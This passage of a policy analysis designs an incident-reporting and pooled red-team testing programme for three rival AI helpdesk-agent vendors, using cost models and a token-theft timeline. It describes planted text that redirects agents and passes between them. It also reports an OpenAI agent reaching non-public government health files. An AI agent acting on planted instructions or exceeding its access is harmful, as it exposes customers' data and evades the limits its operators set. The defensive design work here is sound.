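The Forum relies on trust among six firms and a short list of topics. It warns that a vague mandate leads members to send one another "low-value noise" while urgent information reaches nobody, because no one has the job of receiving it (Frontier Model Forum). SAFE would cover far more organisations and hold them to deadlines. Its drafters wrote that "trust is not a security control", a line the Linux Foundation repeats in presenting the proposal. Part of the difference is size, since the staff of 120 organisations can't know one another the way six security chiefs can. A, B and C are few enough for the Forum's approach, but they compete for the same shop and have less goodwill. They could combine a short list of events with firm deadlines, which are easier to meet when few events qualify.

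OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows what can happen without a deadline. In June 2026 one of its agents gained access to non-public files on a government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later, on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane of OpenAI conceded that the company should have been much faster. He said it contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident of what it has found, but he did not commit to a timetable. Because the company alone judges when it is confident, a deadline that starts at that point gives the victim little protection. Lehane also said that some governments want a deep analysis while others want to hear at once. A short warning followed by a full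 report would serve both.

The cases also differ in purpose. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect to be fined. NASA's system is for learning, whereas a DORA test sends a bank's weaknesses to its supervisor. SAFE asks for a candid confidential account and then a public one. A, B and C would do better to run their programme for learning only and send legally required notices separately.

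Schemes also differ in how many kinds of people may report. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, with most reports coming through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that others had also filed. In the furniture shop's case, the database company could likewise supply missing reports or details.

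### Why a rival might listen and say nothing

A vendor that receives every warning and sends none is a free rider. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that free riding can pay even if sharing costs nothing. In their model, two firms each choose the security spending that minimises their own total cost:

cost to A = (probability of a breach at A × A's loss) + A's security spending

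The probability falls when A spends more. It also falls when B spends more, provided B shares what it learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm would spend $100,000 if it were alone, and that half of a sharing firm's spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version of the model, protection from a rival replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar, and the firms settle on these amounts:

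| | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both share | $66,667 | $66,667 |
| Only B shares | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Both firms are equally safe in all three cases, because each ends up with $100,000 worth of protection. When both share, each spends a third less, but A saves more by learning from B without sharing, because B spends less when A shares and A then has less to learn from it. If A doesn't share, B gets nothing in return and has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, neither will share anything.

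Sharing can also make clients slightly less safe. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm still gains because it saves more than it expects to lose, but the shop does not, because the firm considers the shop's losses only as far as they reduce its own business. A programme for A, B and C therefore needs minimum safeguards.

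Gordon and colleagues' remedy is to charge each firm for the other's breaches. Suppose B, with the best possible spending and sharing, would still have a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $500,000. A would receive $10,000 a year and pay $500,000 if B suffered a breach, so A would act as if B's loss were its own. But the organiser would have to know every firm's risks and verify every loss, and a single payment could ruin a small vendor.

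Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result because their model includes customers. Two competitors choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set prices. Shared information may leak and damage the firm that sent it, but customers buy more when they believe the products are secure. In this model, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share, and the benefits are greatest for large firms and close substitutes. Part of the gain comes from weaker price competition, which helps the vendors but hurts the shop.

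The two models differ on whether sharing wins customers. Helpdesk agents are close substitutes, so Gal-Or and Ghose's result would support an exchange, but only if the shop can tell which vendors contribute. A public list of members in good standing would help it do so. Both results come from mathematical models rather than records of real exchanges, so A cannot use either to predict how its competitors will behave.

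### When a report pays for itself

Suppose A stops an attack that no outsider has noticed and must decide whether to report it. The figures are invented. A makes one such report a year.

- Writing and checking the report costs $5,000.
- There is a 2 per cent chance that it leaks and costs A $250,000 in business, or $5,000 on average.
- The report raises the chance of a $1 million lawsuit or fine by 4 percentage points, which costs $40,000 on average.
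- B and C send six useful warnings a year. Each cuts A's chance of a $600,000 breach by one percentage point, so together they are worth $36,000.

Reporting costs A $50,000. If a safe harbour reduced the added legal risk from 4 points to 1, it would cost $20,000. This table gives A's gain or loss from reporting, compared with saying nothing:

| | No safe harbour | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| A receives the others' warnings whatever it does | −$50,000 | −$20,000 |
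| A receives them only if it reports | −$14,000 | +$16,000 |

A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting but does not stop free riding, because A would still get the warnings without reporting. Making access to the warnings conditional on reporting is not enough on its own either, because with these numbers it works only if the added legal risk is below 2.6 points. The vendors can't grant themselves immunity, but they can reduce the risk by sending short factual notices instead of full traces. If that halved the risk from 4 points to 2, A would gain $6,000 by reporting.

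The calculation leaves out the vendors' shared client. Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm does not change the other's profits, and they note that a firm that profited from a rival's breach would have another reason to keep quiet. If B failed, A might win the shop's business, but the shop might also disconnect all three agents. If disconnection would cost A $400,000 and a warning to B made it 6 percentage points less likely, the warning would be worth $24,000 to A even if B never sent one back.

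### The programme's rules

The right-hand column names the case behind each rule. "New" marks a suggestion that none of the cases supplies.

| Clause | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Host | An independent body that sells no agents and borrows no staff from members receives all reports | NASA; the ban on borrowed staff is new |
| Reporters | Members must report; the database company and shared clients may | SAFE for the duty, MITRE for open submission |
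| Reportable events | Any one of these: an outsider obtains an integration's token; planted text changes what an agent does or enters a record that a rival's agent can read; an agent exposes or alters shared data beyond its task | SAFE, adapted; the wording on tokens and records is new |
| Intent | The agent's or vendor's intentions make no difference | SAFE |
| First warning | The member warns the host within 24 hours of opening an investigation, without having to explain the cause; the host forwards the warning within four hours | New |
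| Full report | Due four business days after the first warning | SAFE |
| Exposed clients | The vendor tells them within 72 hours, or sooner if the law or a contract requires it | SAFE |
| Identities | The host removes the names of the reporter and the client, and replaces tool names that give a product away | NASA and MITRE |
| Permitted uses | Repair, detection and testing; never sales, pricing or product planning | The Forum; the named exclusions are new |
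| Recipients | Security staff with no sales or product role, reached through a named contact with a telephone number | New |
| Customers' data | The host receives the attack text, the order of tool calls and the permissions, with invented details in place of real ones | Ezell and colleagues' redacted extracts; the invented details are new |
| Traces | Each vendor keeps its own for 180 days | New |
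| Minimum safeguards | Tokens work only from listed addresses and expire after 30 days without use | Okta for the addresses; the expiry is new |
| Embargo | Clients get protective advice at once; attack details stay private for 30 days, or less if attackers start using the method; no vendor can extend the period | New |
| Admission | The host decides within 30 days on published conditions | New |
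| Expulsion | Three people from outside the industry decide; an expelled firm still receives urgent warnings | New |

The host is a safeguard, but it could also leak what members share. Gal-Or and Ghose report that a security firm cut ties with CERT, a US reporting centre, in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed the firm's findings to third parties. A helpdesk vendor would have the same complaint if a list of working attacks leaked, so another new rule should require the host to delete each attack text once all members have tested against it and any embargo has ended.

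The 180-day figure is based on the Drift breach, in which the intruders entered Salesloft's systems 151 days before anyone revoked the tokens. Vendors should also keep copies of the outside content their agents read. The co-founders of AIUC, which insures AI agents, point out in SC Media that a web page with planted instructions may change or vanish before investigators see it. They also want a common report format covering which safeguards failed and whether earlier tests had revealed the problem.

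### Two borderline events

An event is reportable if it meets any one condition on the list. In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that existing US state laws cover an agent's break-in that caused little financial harm, and argues that basic reporting should not depend on meeting several disputed conditions at once. In doubtful cases, it can help to ask whether another member's agent could run into the same cause.

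Suppose someone tries to use C's token from an unknown address and the address list blocks the attempt. C must report it even though the block worked and no data was lost, because the attempt shows that someone has already stolen a valid token. Okta's logs held the same kind of evidence during the Drift thefts.

In the other example, B's agent tells a customer the delivery date of someone else with the same name. B must tell the shop, because a stranger has received a customer's data. If B's own code confused the two people, A and C have nothing to learn and B need not report it to the host. If the shop's database merged the two records, A's and C's agents would make the same mistake, so B must report it. If B doesn't know the cause within 24 hours, it should send the warning and correct it later.

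With so few members, B can often guess who sent a warning, so A's protection has to come mostly from the permitted-use limit.

Deleting names also conflicts with conditional access, because the host must know who contributes. The host could keep a quarterly tally of each member's reports, separate from the reports themselves, and delete the reporter's name after the full report. A lawyer with a subpoena would then learn that A had reported something in the spring but not what. A member with no reports may have had no incidents, so the host should look for signs of concealment in the yearly test and in alerts from the database company before it accuses anyone.

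### The yearly pooled test

| Part | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All three agents work on a copy of the shop's database filled with invented customers; testers plant text and follow it from one agent to the next | Gray Swan's invented shops; the chain of agents is new |
| Live check | Testers list the real tokens, their permissions and their last use, but do not use them | New |
| Consent | The vendors, the database company and the shop sign in advance, as do model developers whose terms require it | DORA for the written agreement; the shop's signature is new |
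| Tester | The host hires and pays the tester from members' fees | New |
| Shared faults | A tester that finds a fault in its own test environment tells all members at once | New |
| Stop rule | Any signatory can stop the test; testers must stop if a real customer's record appears or an agent reaches an outside system | New |
| Findings | Each vendor receives the attacks that beat its own agent; all three learn how text passed between agents; the shop and the database company receive findings about their own settings | Gray Swan, extended |
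| Scores | The host publishes no ranking | DORA |

The consent rule gives the shop and the database company a veto. If the database company refuses, the testers can still build an imitation of its product, as Gray Swan does, but they can't check live tokens. That check is the part of the test most likely to have found Zscaler's forgotten Drift token, so the vendors should seek the company's agreement first. The shop gives up little by consenting, because no tester reads its customers' records.

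The host should name someone who can apply the stop rule. That person should treat any alert that can't be matched to the testers' log within 30 minutes as a real attack. The testers should also follow the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers.

The host should rerun every successful paragraph against all three agents. Each vendor should then rerun the paragraphs it has received whenever it changes its model, because a yearly test would otherwise go out of date within months.

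### Small firms and rule-breakers

Suppose a fourth vendor, D, with eight employees, asks to join. Existing members have a commercial reason to delay it, and vague criteria make delay easy. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford of Nvidia defended the Open Secure AI Alliance's vetting by saying that there are some companies and organisations "you may not want to be part of this". Some screening is reasonable, since a criminal could set up a company to collect attack texts. The host should check only that D sells an agent with access to shared data, has a security contact who answers at night, keeps its traces and has verifiable owners.

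Fees should rise with revenue, because Gal-Or and Ghose find that larger firms gain more from sharing, and a flat fee would be hardest on the vendors least able to pay. D should have six months to meet the token safeguards. It should also get full access from the first day, because it has no reports to offer yet.

A firm should face expulsion for deliberately hiding a reportable event or for using a warning to win business. An honest but late report should not be grounds for expulsion, or members would hide events they had failed to report on time. If B were expelled, it would lose the full reports, the test results and its place on the public list, but it would still receive urgent warnings. Cutting it off completely would leave the shop's data exposed and could look like an illegal boycott.

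This leniency weakens the incentive to report. If urgent warnings make up half of the $36,000 in the calculation above, expulsion would cost a vendor only $18,000, less than the $20,000 reporting costs even with a safe harbour. The public list would then have to make up the difference, which it can do only if clients such as the shop ask to see it before they buy.

### A token theft at A, day by day

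Suppose a thief steals A's tokens while the shop is still setting up its list of approved addresses. Day 1 is a Monday.

| Time | What happens | What B and C know |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A thief enters A's cloud and copies the tokens of several clients | Nothing |
| Day 3 | The thief opens the shop's database and exports 500 support tickets | Nothing |
| Day 4, 9 a.m. | The database company sees A's token in use from a strange address and alerts A and the host | Nothing |
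| Day 4, 10 a.m. | A opens an investigation, revokes its tokens and tells the shop | Whatever the shop chooses to tell them |
| Day 4, 1 p.m. | A sends the host the thief's addresses, the times and the type of token | Nothing more |
| Day 4, 3 p.m. | The host forwards these details without A's name | Which addresses to search for, and that a thief held a valid token |
| Day 4, 6 p.m. | B finds that the thief has used one of its keys, which an employee had pasted into a ticket; B revokes the key and tells the shop and the host | B knows that the thief reached its system |
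| Day 5 | The host warns A and C that the thief is searching tickets for keys | C finds two of its own keys in old tickets and replaces them |
| Day 7, 10 a.m. | A's 72 hours to notify every exposed client run out | Nothing more |
| Day 10 | A's full report explains that it kept all its clients' tokens in one place, which a forgotten test account could open | C finds that it stores tokens the same way and separates them |
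| Day 34 | The embargo ends and the host publishes the method | The public now knows it too |

A warns B and C five hours after revoking its tokens. In the Drift breach, customers waited six days between the revocation and the publication of usable addresses. If A had not warned B and C until day 10, when it was confident of the cause, the thief could have used B's key for six more days.

The programme does not protect the 500 tickets, because the thief took them before anyone noticed. It also does little to hide A's identity, because A's agent stops working for the shop on the day the warning goes out. B's sales staff may well guess what happened, although the permitted-use limit bars them from using the report in their pitch.

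The early warning depended on another company. If the database company had not noticed the strange address, or had lacked an arrangement for reporting it, the 24 hours would not have started until A found the intruder itself.
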